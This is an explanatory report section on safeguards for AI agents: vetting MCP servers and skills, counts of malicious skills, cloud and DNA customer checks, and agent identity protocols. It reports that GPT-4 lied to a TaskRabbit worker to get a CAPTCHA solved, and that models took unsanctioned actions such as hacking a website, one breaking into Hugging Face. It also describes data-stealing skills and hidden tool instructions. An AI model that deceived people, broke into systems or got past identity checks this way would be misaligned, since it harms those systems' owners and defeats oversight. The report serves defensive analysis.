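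Vendors disagree about how common unattended buying is. CloudEagle calls agents that approve their own requests "the default setup" in several kinds of work, including purchasing. Ilan Zerbib, the head of Sapiom, said in Mastercard's announcement that most agent projects stall before deployment because payment systems built for people can't authorise an agent. Neither company gives figures, and each sells a product for the problem it describes.

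In the one survey CloudEagle cites, the research firm Gartner asked 302 cybersecurity leaders about employees' use of AI, and 69% of their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. The survey didn't measure unattended purchases by AI agents, and the tools may never have bought anything. But the result suggests that a survey of managers would undercount such purchases, since some managers wouldn't know about the agents. Payment records would be a better source. A company could count the purchases in which no person acted between the request and the payment, if its records show separately who requested, approved and paid for each one.

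## Choosing and installing tools from marketplaces

An agent often needs a tool it doesn't have. To take delivery orders, the bakery's site has to work out how far each customer lives from the shop, so the agent looks for a tool that measures distances. It can find and install one in a minute or so, perhaps from a marketplace where nobody has tested it.

### What people checked before installing software

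A careful person used to look up who made a program, read a few reviews and check what access it would get. IT departments did this more formally. They tested the program, asked where the company's data would go, refused products they didn't trust, and kept a list of what they had installed so they knew which computers needed an urgent fix. Their process served all four functions of a checkpoint.

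Plenty of software never went through review by an IT department. A small bakery doesn't have one, and programmers have long installed free packages by typing a single line. But the programmer had at least chosen the package, often because a colleague used it.

### How an agent finds and connects to a tool

Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it needs. By December 2025 there were more than 10,000 public servers, according to Darinor's *How to Vet an MCP Server Before You Install It* (2026).

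The bakery's agent might go through these steps:

1. It searches a registry or the web for a distance tool, or remembers one from its training data.
2. It compares the descriptions and picks a server.
3. It adds the server to its settings. The server may run on the owner's computer or on the publisher's.
4. The server returns a list of its tools, and the agent sends it a customer's address.

An agent that chooses a tool by its marketplace description may be relying on little more than an advertisement, because the publisher wrote the description. Choosing a tool from memory is no safer. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents install abandoned servers they know from training data, and that nobody is fixing the serious flaws in them.

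Agents can also use skills, which are folders of written instructions and sometimes scripts for the agent to run. Installing one means copying the folder to where the agent looks for skills. The agent then follows the instructions with whatever access it already has, which may include the owner's files and passwords.

Approval prompts for tool calls can come too late to help. In November 2026 the security company Apiiro described two fake MCP servers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The servers installed data-stealing software as soon as an agent started them, before it had called any tool (ThreatRoundup, *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You*, 2026). A useful checkpoint therefore has to come before installation. In Claude Code's default mode, a second AI model would normally review the installation command, and the bakery's owner might never see it.

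Companies often have no such checkpoint either. Darinor cites a Clutch Security finding that 86% of MCP servers run on developers' own machines, where there is usually no purchasing review.

### Who may publish and who reviews

The official MCP Registry is a public list that stores each server's name, description and location, but not its code. Anyone can publish after proving control of a GitHub account or a web domain, so a stranger can't list a server under a bank's domain. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry is still in preview and leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to the marketplaces that copy the list.

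In Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the registry's maintainers tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". They remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but not servers with security flaws. A removed entry stays readable with the status "deleted", and other marketplaces decide for themselves whether to drop it.

This arrangement works only if someone downstream checks the servers. GitHub (2025) launched its own registry with a curated selection of servers, the kind of filter the maintainers rely on. But another marketplace could copy the whole list without scanning anything, and each party might assume that another had scanned the servers.

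OpenAI and Anthropic review tools before listing them. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes a directory for ChatGPT and Codex, where a plugin can contain MCP connections, skills or both. Publishers must verify their identity as a person or business. After automated checks, a review team tests any plugin with an MCP connection, using an account the publisher supplies. The publisher also provides five requests the plugin should handle and three it shouldn't carry out.

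Anthropic accepts MCP servers into its directory from organisations on its Team or Enterprise plans. Each tool's description must match what the tool does. The directory policy bans tools that contain hidden instructions or direct Claude to fetch new instructions from elsewhere. Tools that move money need Anthropic's written permission, so the bakery's agent normally couldn't find a payment tool in the directory.

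Collections of skills are more open. ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Since February 2026, ClawHub has scanned every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service. It automatically approves skills rated harmless, adds warnings to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). Two other collections, skillsmp and skills.rest, mainly index skills from public GitHub projects, so developers may be listed there without applying.

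Some registries list tools that charge for each call. OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, runs one where developers register a tool with its price and agents pay through x402. OpenSea's *x402 Micropayments* explains that the seller's server checks the caller's signature and right to use the tool before taking payment. These checks protect the seller, but the guide describes no review of the tool or its updates and no procedure for removing a listing.

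*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes how Unbrowse, a marketplace of tools for using websites, rechecks its listings. Software on each user's machine tests the tools every six hours and flags any whose responses have changed. Tools that stop working disappear from search results until they pass again. These tests check whether a tool works, so they could miss a working tool that steals data.

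| Marketplace | Who may publish | Review before listing | Review of updates | Who can remove or block a listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Anyone with a verified GitHub account or domain | Checks the publisher's name, not the code | No code review | The maintainers, but not the publisher |
| OpenAI's directory | Verified people and businesses | Automated checks and a review team | Review of new packages, daily scans of hosted tools | OpenAI can withhold a plugin or a single tool |
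| Anthropic's directory | Team and Enterprise organisations, for MCP servers | Review against its policy | Scans of plugins, but no resubmission for a server's tools | Anthropic or the publisher |
| ClawHub | Outside developers | Automated scan | Daily scans | ClawHub |

### Tools that change after approval

A publisher can change a hosted tool after it passes review. OpenAI scans listed servers every day and releases changes that pass automated checks. New tools stay unavailable until OpenAI approves them, and if a change to an existing tool fails, the approved description stays in use. Anthropic lets publishers change a listed server's tools without resubmitting. But it scans each new version of a plugin and keeps offering the last published version if the new one fails.

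The daily scan evaluates what OpenAI calls metadata, such as a tool's description. If the bakery's distance tool began storing customers' addresses but its description stayed the same, the scan might not detect the change.

Software on the owner's computer can change too. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found that a server fixed to one release had run with 15 different sets of supporting packages in five weeks. The launcher kept the named release but sometimes downloaded newer versions of the supporting packages. Corelight then examined 35 servers and found a similar weakness in the recommended installation of 23. The sample came from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's own lab, so it doesn't give a rate for all servers.

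Attackers can also exploit abandoned web addresses. Ox Security studied servers in three registries and found that over 2% of their 5,095 hostnames no longer led anywhere. Muncaster (2026) reports in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* that some were for sale. A buyer could impersonate the original server, and an agent with the old listing would connect to the impostor.

### How many tools are malicious or unsafe

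*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful large count of malicious skills. The team collected 98,380 skills from skillsmp and skills.rest in January 2026 and found suspicious patterns in 4,287. They ran each of these in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and watched what it did. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 that had set off an alarm and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

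That rate is a minimum, because Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If the same share holds for the rest, there were about 78 more, which would raise the rate to 0.24%. The true rate could be even higher, since another 93.2% of the rechecked skills contained triggers that hadn't gone off during the 60-second test. *Do Not Mention This to the User* also traces more than half of the confirmed skills to a single attacker.

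*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a later study, reports a much higher figure. It examined 6,309 skills from skillsmp and ClawHub in July and August. An AI model read each skill's files, and an agent ran all but three. This method rated 206 skills as malicious and 132 as suspicious, together 5.4% of the total.

The two rates measure different things. Liu and colleagues counted a skill only if they saw it misbehave and judged that its author meant harm, while Pandey and colleagues counted an AI model's scores. About a third of the skills in their sample with any sign of a threat were openly tools for offensive security, which a professional tester might want. They left out both the most popular skills and those that nobody used. When they repeated 89 scans, 84% gave the same verdict.

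Attackers who hide their purpose seem to be rarer. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and identified 82 (about 0.06%) that concealed a harmful function behind a legitimate one. People reviewed only a sample of the flagged skills, so this is also a minimum.

A skill with a harmless purpose can still be unsafe to install. Pandey and colleagues found that seven in ten skills had at least one powerful capability, such as running commands or reading passwords. Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 showed no sign of bad intent. A mistake in one of them, or a malicious web page that misleads the agent, could do serious damage.

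There is more evidence that MCP servers are flawed than that they are malicious. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) detected vulnerabilities in 1.2% to 4.4% of the servers in each of four registries. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, scanned 10,121 servers for a wider range of problems, including tools that are safe separately but dangerous together. For example, one tool might refuse to run a forbidden command while another on the same server lets an attacker get around the refusal. The scan produced 27,123 reports. Zha and colleagues tested 150 of them, from 100 servers, and reproduced the problem in 124. Most of the reports are therefore probably real, but they don't show what share of servers are unsafe, because one server can have many flaws.

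Other scanners are far less dependable. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a July 2026 study of 64,611 servers, which found that existing scanners rated 96.89% of them as risky and that these warnings were unreliable. A warning that applies to nearly every server doesn't help the bakery's agent choose between them. Schipper's own scanner, by contrast, puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

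### The ClawHub incident

On 1 February 2026 the security company Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious, almost 12%. It linked 335 of them to one campaign it called ClawHavoc. According to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*, the skills looked legitimate, but their instructions told users to download and run something else first.

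The rate is about 75 times what Liu and colleagues measured elsewhere a month earlier. A single group had flooded a small marketplace, so neither figure is a good guide to what an agent will find on other sites or in other months.

According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ClawHub responded by introducing the VirusTotal scans and has since removed the skills from these early campaigns or marked them as malicious. TechInformed reported that OpenClaw's maintainers described the scanning as "not a silver bullet". The scans restored a chance to refuse a skill, but ClawHub introduced them only after it had carried hundreds of harmful ones.

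### Which remedies help

Verifying publishers may be useful even though it can't show that a publisher is honest, and criminals can register domains as easily as anyone else. A few groups account for much of the known malware. If new identities are slow or expensive to obtain, a marketplace that bans one publisher can remove hundreds of skills and make it harder for their author to return. OpenAI's identity check probably works better for this than requiring control of a GitHub account, because GitHub accounts are free.

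A signed version proves who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. The bakery would know that it had received the distance tool its agent chose, but the signature wouldn't show whether the tool is safe. For software on the owner's computer, the signature also has to cover the supporting packages. Corelight froze five servers completely, and none of their packages changed across 457 launches in two weeks. But frozen software doesn't receive security fixes, so somebody has to review and install updates. One of the five servers already had 40 outdated packages on the day Corelight froze it.

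Signing offers less protection when the tool runs on the publisher's computer, because the user never receives the code. Skill marketplaces also give users little to compare. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that only one of the marketplaces it studied, ClawHub, provided version information.

Automated scanning is the only remedy that can keep up with the number of listings. Two crawls of skillsmp a month apart found 15,082 and then 73,193 skills. Reviewing each new skill for five minutes would take about 4,800 hours, or a month's work for 30 people. But simple scans produce many false alarms. Pattern matching flagged 4,287 skills for Liu and colleagues, who could confirm only 3.7% of them as malicious. Blocking every flagged skill would have removed many legitimate ones, and putting a warning on each would soon have taught users to ignore warnings. Running the suspicious tools and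 having people examine the worst cases is slower but far more accurate.

A company can instead keep an allowlist, a list of approved tools that its agents may install. This returns the decision to the IT department, and the company can publish the list through a private registry that works with the same software as public ones. An allowlist suits a company with staff to maintain it. The bakery's owner could more simply let the agent install tools from a reviewed directory and require it to ask before using any other source, which should rarely be necessary.

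Permission limits reduce the damage from a bad tool even when every check has missed it, as they do with a subagent. A skill has a field where its author can list the tools it uses, but the field offers almost no protection. In at least one major agent, listing a tool removes its approval prompt without restricting anything. Pandey and colleagues found that the field was filled in for only 12.7% of the skills they could check, and 59% of those entries left out something the skill could do.

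The limits therefore have to come from the software that runs the agent, for example a sandbox that contains only the files the tool needs. Given the combinations that Zha and colleagues found, the limits should also cover what the tools can do together. The owner should avoid broad permanent approvals. In Ox Security's test, a user allowed a malicious server to read a harmless file and chose "always allow". The server then read a sensitive file without another prompt. Muncaster reports that Anthropic called this documented behaviour.

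### Delay, fees and the owner's power

Central review can take a long time. In *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer named Jonathan hesitated to make small improvements because approval might take another 90 days. A later reply said that publication should now be much faster. A few complaints don't establish how long reviews typically take, but delay can itself be dangerous. If the distance tool leaked addresses, a fix that waited weeks for approval would leave customers exposed. Letting hosted tools update after an automated check avoids most of that wait, but means relying on the scan.

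Listing a tool in Anthropic's directory is free, and Anthropic says it offers no faster review to favoured companies. Publishers still have to pay for the plan that lets them submit a server, and to prepare test accounts, examples and documentation. These requirements are a small burden for a large software company, but a volunteer who wrote a distance tool over a weekend may choose an open marketplace that doesn't have them.

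The owner of a marketplace also decides what its users can easily find. Anthropic's directory excludes advertising, tools that move money, and most tools that generate images. Anthropic's earlier terms for MCP servers let it remove any server at any time for any reason. Some of these rules, particularly the one on money, have sound safety reasons. But AI companies also make their own tools, so they are reviewing products that may compete with theirs. OpenAI lets publishers appeal its decisions, but only to OpenAI itself.

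Open registries limit this power, because several directories can draw on the same list and apply different standards. People can also install some tools without a directory. OpenAI, for example, doesn't accept plugins containing a certain kind of automatic script, but lets users add them to its desktop software by hand. A programmer can inspect the code before adding a plugin this way, but the bakery's owner would have to trust either the directory's choices or the agent's.

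## Customer checks for cloud computing and DNA synthesis

Researchers and governments have proposed know-your-customer checks for rented computing power and made-to-order DNA, in which a company verifies a customer's real identity before providing the service. Enough computing power could run many copies of a stolen or unsupervised AI model, and the wrong piece of DNA could help someone make a biological weapon. Small websites and tools that measure delivery distances can do only limited damage, so their suppliers can reasonably sell to customers they barely know.

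### Renting computing power

AI agents need computing power to run, so the companies that rent it out are well placed to limit them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require these companies to check their customers. Government and industry would set a threshold of computing power, adjust it over time, and exempt customers below it. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would also have to build the capacity to run the scheme and persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

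Egan and Heim wanted the threshold to cover developers of the most advanced models, but training such a model takes far more computing power than running a finished one. Suppose an AI chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent and can run one copy of a small model. The bakery's $500 would pay for one copy for 200 hours, or 200 copies for one hour. A threshold meant for training would miss both rentals, and one low enough to include them would also cover students and small businesses. Providers could instead look for sudden changes in usage, since a bakery that rents 200 chips overnight is unusual even if the bill is small.

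On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would require cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run a "Customer Identification Program". According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024), they would have to verify the identities of foreign customers and of their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a customer. The rule also has provisions on training large AI models. Its main purpose was to stop foreign hackers from using American computers to attack American targets, so it mostly wouldn't cover an agent working for a US customer.

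The Department of Commerce had not finalised the rule by March 2025 and doesn't appear to have done so since. The proposal rested on two executive orders, and President Trump withdrew one, the Biden administration's main order on AI. The other dealt with foreign cyberattacks, so the withdrawal didn't necessarily end the proposal. For now, US cloud providers mostly decide for themselves how much information to request from new customers.

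### How DNA companies screen an order

Biologists routinely order DNA online from companies that make the requested sequence and mail it to them. Companies began checking these orders long before AI agents existed. Scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and private groups had developed screening software by the middle of that decade (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2006, somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that hadn't properly vetted the purchase (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*).

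A DNA synthesis company that screens carefully checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the requested sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that even a small supplier could verify a customer's institutional email address, affiliation and delivery address. For a riskier order, it could also ask for licences or contact the institution's biosafety officer, who oversees safety in its laboratories.

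A match doesn't mean the customer is dangerous, because vaccine researchers also need DNA from pathogens. The company has to find out why the customer wants the sequence, then decide whether to ship, refuse or report the order. This process serves all four functions of a checkpoint, as companies designed it to. But Zakaria and colleagues note that the criteria for a legitimate customer are often open to interpretation, so two careful companies could reach different decisions about the same order.

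### What the US, UK and EU require

As of December 2026, most DNA screening is still voluntary. The US has gone furthest towards changing that. On 5 November the White House issued a policy that will require federally funded life sciences researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

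To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) using a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the previous framework, suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

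The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* includes an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may choose to screen everyone, but those with only privately funded customers have little reason to bear the cost. Bills in both houses of Congress would close this gap, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of DNA-printing machines.

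The UK government's 2024 *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* aims to reduce misuse while supporting legitimate research, but suppliers don't have to follow it. In August 2026 ministers were considering a law, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). One option was to amend existing legislation to require suppliers to verify that customers were legitimate and report suspicious requests to the authorities.

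The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a European Biotech Act. In its proposal to the Council of the EU, it cited "divergent or absent national rules" on screening. Parliament and the Council have an equal say in the final text, according to the European Parliament's summary of the bill, *European Biotech Act*. Health ministers held only a first debate on the bill in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, but the same day they agreed a position on a companion directive covering genetically modified microorganisms and the processing of organs.

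| | Status in December 2026 | Who would have to screen | Consequence of breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Federal policy, in full force from October 2027 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Buyers can lose federal funding |
| UK | Voluntary guidance, with a law under consideration | Nobody yet | None |
| EU | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue |

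### An agent that orders for a verified customer

Customer checks assume that whoever passed the check also decides what to buy. When an agent does the buying, that assumption can be false even if nobody lied. Suppose the bakery's owner shows a cloud provider a passport in January so that the agent can rent a chip to make pictures of cakes. In March, the agent reads a malicious web page and rents 200 chips for someone else without the owner's knowledge. The provider's records still correctly identify the owner as the customer.

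A provider could deal with this by contacting the owner before allowing a large increase. The message would have to go through a channel the agent doesn't control, because an agent with access to the owner's mailbox could reply as the owner. An identifier for the agent would also help by showing that software placed the order and on whose authority.

In DNA synthesis, sequence screening works equally well whether a person or an AI agent places the order, but the customer check is more vulnerable. If a university's agent orders DNA through a trusted account, the supplier may rely on the university's reputation even if no scientist has looked at the sequence. For flagged orders, the supplier could require an explanation from a named scientist and confirm it with the university's biosafety officer. Few orders should need this, so the university would be less likely to approve them without reviewing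 them.

US universities will also have reason to be careful about which AI agents can place orders, because a single violation could put the whole university's funding at risk. The new policy requires suppliers to keep records of their dealings with customers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Those records would be more useful if they showed whether a person or an AI agent answered the supplier's questions.

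Synthetic DNA has to be delivered, and somebody usually has to receive it and work with it in a laboratory, where colleagues may ask what it is for. A cloud customer can start using a rented computer immediately, with no delivery and no colleague to ask questions. Automated laboratories could remove some of this protection from DNA orders, which is a reason to put the stricter check before the sale.

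### Resellers

When a provider sells through a reseller, it may not know who the final buyer is. The reseller knows the buyer but may not be able to recognise a dangerous order. Each might assume that the other has done the checks.

The proposed cloud rule would deal with this by requiring foreign resellers of US services to identify their own customers. The new DNA policy is more flexible. According to CITI Program, suppliers, manufacturers and third-party vendors can meet the requirements "individually or jointly", so a reseller could verify the buyer while the manufacturer screens the sequence. That avoids checking everything twice, but it works only if the companies agree in advance who does what and whoever investigates a flagged order can see both sets of records.

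Agents may make resale more common. A company could sell research done by agents, renting computers or ordering DNA under its own name for hundreds of clients. The provider would have good records on the company but wouldn't know who its clients were. The proposed question about beneficial owners wouldn't fully solve this, because clients don't own the company that serves them. The provider would also have to ask who each unusual order was for.

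### People hired by agents

An agent that can't pass a check itself could pay a person to help. In 2023, OpenAI described an early case from tests of its GPT-4 model. The model claimed to have poor eyesight and persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The test showed that a person might help without knowing that the request came from software, but not that the model could have managed alone, because a researcher carried out some of the steps for it.

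An AI agent could hire someone to pass an identity check with their own passport and address. The provider would know who opened the account but not who asked for it. The worker might know little more, especially if the agent split the job among several people. Even so, the process would again include a person who can become suspicious and refuse, and whom investigators can question later.

Checking a customer's legitimacy should work better here than checking their identity. A cloud provider that asks only for a name and document would probably accept someone hired to place the order. A DNA supplier that also asks for a laboratory, a research purpose and a biosafety officer has more chances to notice that something is wrong. For very large orders, cloud providers could also ask whether the customer is buying for someone else and what the computing is for. For small orders, the burden of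 these questions would outweigh their benefit.

### Whether identity checks stop agents

RepliBench (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is a set of 86 tasks that test what an AI model would need to do to copy itself and keep running, including obtaining money and computing power. The five leading models tested could start computers at cloud providers, but they struggled with know-your-customer checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task.

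The institute concluded that these models didn't pose a credible threat of copying themselves, but that this could change soon if models improved at the remaining steps or had human help. Identity checks were therefore among the few barriers that still stopped the models in early 2025. The models it tested are now several generations old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

An agent that can break into other people's systems might not need an account of its own. The Star reported in August 2026 that the institute had found models from OpenAI and Anthropic taking "unsanctioned" actions during safety tests, including hacking a website. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face a month earlier hadn't bought anything. Customer checks can't prevent such break-ins, so providers also have to protect the accounts of customers they have already verified.

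### Cost and privacy

DNA suppliers have complained for years about competitors that save money by not screening. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem, because a careful company pays for safety that benefits everyone and may lose customers to a cheaper, faster rival. Requiring every supplier to screen would remove much of that disadvantage.

Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a UK analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. They expect a similar result in the US and point out that free screening software has reduced the cost for small companies. Any such figure depends heavily on guesses about how likely a rare disaster is and how much harm it would do. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on EU funding and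 a mandatory rule. Zakaria and colleagues, one of whom works at RAND Europe, say the British and European analyses can favour screening even after allowing for suppliers' and researchers' concerns.

Industry support for a DNA screening law is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA synthesis companies signed an open letter asking for one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies would bear little of the cost, so the DNA makers' support is more telling, although large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules could entrench large companies, and suggest expanding the market for independent screening services so that small suppliers don't have to build their own.

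The cost to government is less certain. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the US policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects a great deal of extra work for universities' biosafety officers. Officers with too many orders to confirm may approve them as carelessly as people approve agents' commands.

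Privacy is a stronger objection to checks on cloud customers than to checks on DNA buyers. Most people never order DNA, but millions use cloud services, and some of them, such as journalists and dissidents, have good reasons not to hand over a passport. A provider that stores identity documents also becomes a target for thieves. Egan and Heim's threshold would reduce these risks by exempting most customers. An independent service could also check the documents, tell the provider only that the customer had passed, and keep the name in case of a lawful request. For DNA orders, the concern is that a sequence can reveal a company's unpublished research, and the US policy requires suppliers to keep their screening records for eight years.

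### Foreign providers and privately owned machines

Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide, less than 10%, have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so, and the count gives small and large suppliers equal weight. The large Chinese supplier BGI, for instance, belongs to an industry group whose members commit to screening, although China has no national rule. The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

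They also want to keep DNA cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy, and to avoid revealing which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. These aims partly conflict. The US government plans to publish a list of approved suppliers because honest buyers need one, but the list would also draw attention to companies that aren't on it.

National rules can still affect foreign companies. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers make 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases, so many foreign suppliers will want to qualify to sell to them. They estimate that US screening requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, but this assumes a rule that covers the whole US market, and the November policy does not. The proposed US rule for cloud computing would cover American providers and their foreign resellers but not foreign companies with their own data centres,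 so Egan and Heim included international agreement in their plan.

A cloud check also doesn't cover a model that runs on its operator's own chips. Defenders of the checks can reply that buying hundreds of chips takes longer and costs more upfront than renting them for an hour, and also leaves records. The check would still slow an agent with a modest budget, but probably not a government or a rich criminal group.

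DNA synthesis has a similar gap, because laboratories can buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site. The November policy requires new machines to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older machines are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require them to.

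## Identifying agents and deciding whether to admit them

Customer checks identify a person or a company, but an agent's request reaches a shop as ordinary web traffic. Before deciding how to treat the request, the shop may want to know whether an agent sent it, whose agent it is and what that agent is allowed to do. Shops rarely had to ask these questions separately, because the person typing was usually the customer and was allowed to do anything a customer could.

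Researchers and companies have proposed ways to identify agents and to decide whether to admit them. Large banks and retailers are already deciding which agents to let in, without waiting for those proposals.

### Identifiers for AI agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Chan and colleagues, proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session with Claude 3. Anyone about to deal with that instance could use the identifier to look up information about it. The paper compares this to aviation, where an identifier refers to a particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other 747s.

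The identifier has to belong to the instance because millions of people may use copies of the same model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that a model's hash, a short code computed from its files, is the same for every copy of a release. The bakery's agent and a swindler's agent could therefore show identical codes.

A later paper by Chan and colleagues, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), describes how identifiers could help after something goes wrong. An operating system numbers each running program, so it can stop or restrict one without shutting down the rest. Similarly, if the bakery's agent began sending a shop hundreds of orders an hour, the shop could report the agent's identifier, and the company that runs the agent could stop it without cutting off other customers.

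### Authenticated delegation

An identifier doesn't show who sent the agent or what they allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, proposes letting other parties verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for what it is trying to do. The user creates a digital authorisation for one agent, and the service checks it.

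The paper argues that this needn't differ much from how people already let a calendar app read their appointments. Such apps commonly use OAuth, a standard that gives the app a limited token instead of the user's password. A related standard, OpenID Connect, adds a statement identifying the user. *Provable Authority* (2026) summarises a proposal by South and colleagues to extend both standards with credentials specific to agents. A shop's records could then show that the bakery's agent placed an order for the owner, instead of showing only the owner's name.

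The protocol in *Provable Authority* rechecks an agent's authority before each transaction, using the same company record that governs employees. If a bakery cut its manager's purchasing limit, the lower limit would apply to the manager's agent too.

The permissions can also be too broad from the start. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a language model may select them. Cryptography can stop a subagent from broadening the permissions it receives, but it can't detect that they were already too broad. As with mandates, services also have to enforce the limits.

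### Signed web requests

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their internet address or the name a program sends. Neither is reliable, because any program can copy a name, and thousands of a cloud provider's customers may share a range of addresses. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard that Cloudflare engineers helped write, uses digital signatures instead. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key, and its software signs each request with a matching private key that the company keeps secret. The website uses the public key to check that the request came from that company and that nobody has altered the signed parts.

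Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol applies the same idea to shopping. Forkast's *What is agent identity* describes it as a way to verify agents that make payments, and dates its introduction to October 2025. The signed request can indicate whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay, and include data that helps the shop recognise a returning customer.

A signed request can confirm that a visitor is an agent, but a missing signature doesn't show that the visitor is human, because it could be an agent whose operator doesn't sign requests.

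### Know Your Agent

Identity and payment companies use the label "Know Your Agent" for a range of products modelled on know-your-customer checks, not for a single standard. Typically, somebody checks the business behind an agent, records who is responsible for the agent and what it may do, and issues a credential that shops can verify.

In Forkast's example, a company gives its purchasing agent its own cryptographic identity, a human owner (the procurement director) and a list of permissions, such as reading suppliers' proposals. A shop would want similar information about another company's agent, but it can't look in that company's register, so it has to trust whoever checked the agent.

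The comparison with customer checks is imperfect because agents can change quickly. A passport still identifies the same person a year later, but an agent's supplier may replace its model within a week, and its user may give it new tools at any time. A check on the responsible company or person therefore stays useful longer than a test of how the agent behaves.

### One request from the bakery's agent

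Suppose the bakery's agent wants to buy a $30 counter sign with a code that customers can scan to reach the new ordering site. The owner has authorised the agent to buy shop displays for up to $40 until Friday. An identity provider, such as the company where the owner logs in, has confirmed that the authorisation came from the owner. A sign shop that used both signed requests and delegation credentials might handle the order like this:

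1. The agent requests the page for the sign. Its software signs the request, including the shop's web address, the time and an expiry a few minutes later.
2. The shop finds the public key of the company that runs the agent and verifies the signature. It now knows that one of that company's agents is visiting.
3. The agent puts the sign in a cart and presents its delegation credential. The shop checks that the credential comes from an identity provider it trusts, that it hasn't expired and that nobody has withdrawn it.
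4. The shop sends a random number, which the agent signs with the key named in the credential. A thief who copied the credential but not the key would fail this test.
5. The shop compares the order with the credential and with its own rules. The $30 sign passes, and the order goes to payment, where a mandate can show that the owner agreed to pay.
6. The shop stores the agent's identifier with the order, in case it has to report a problem.

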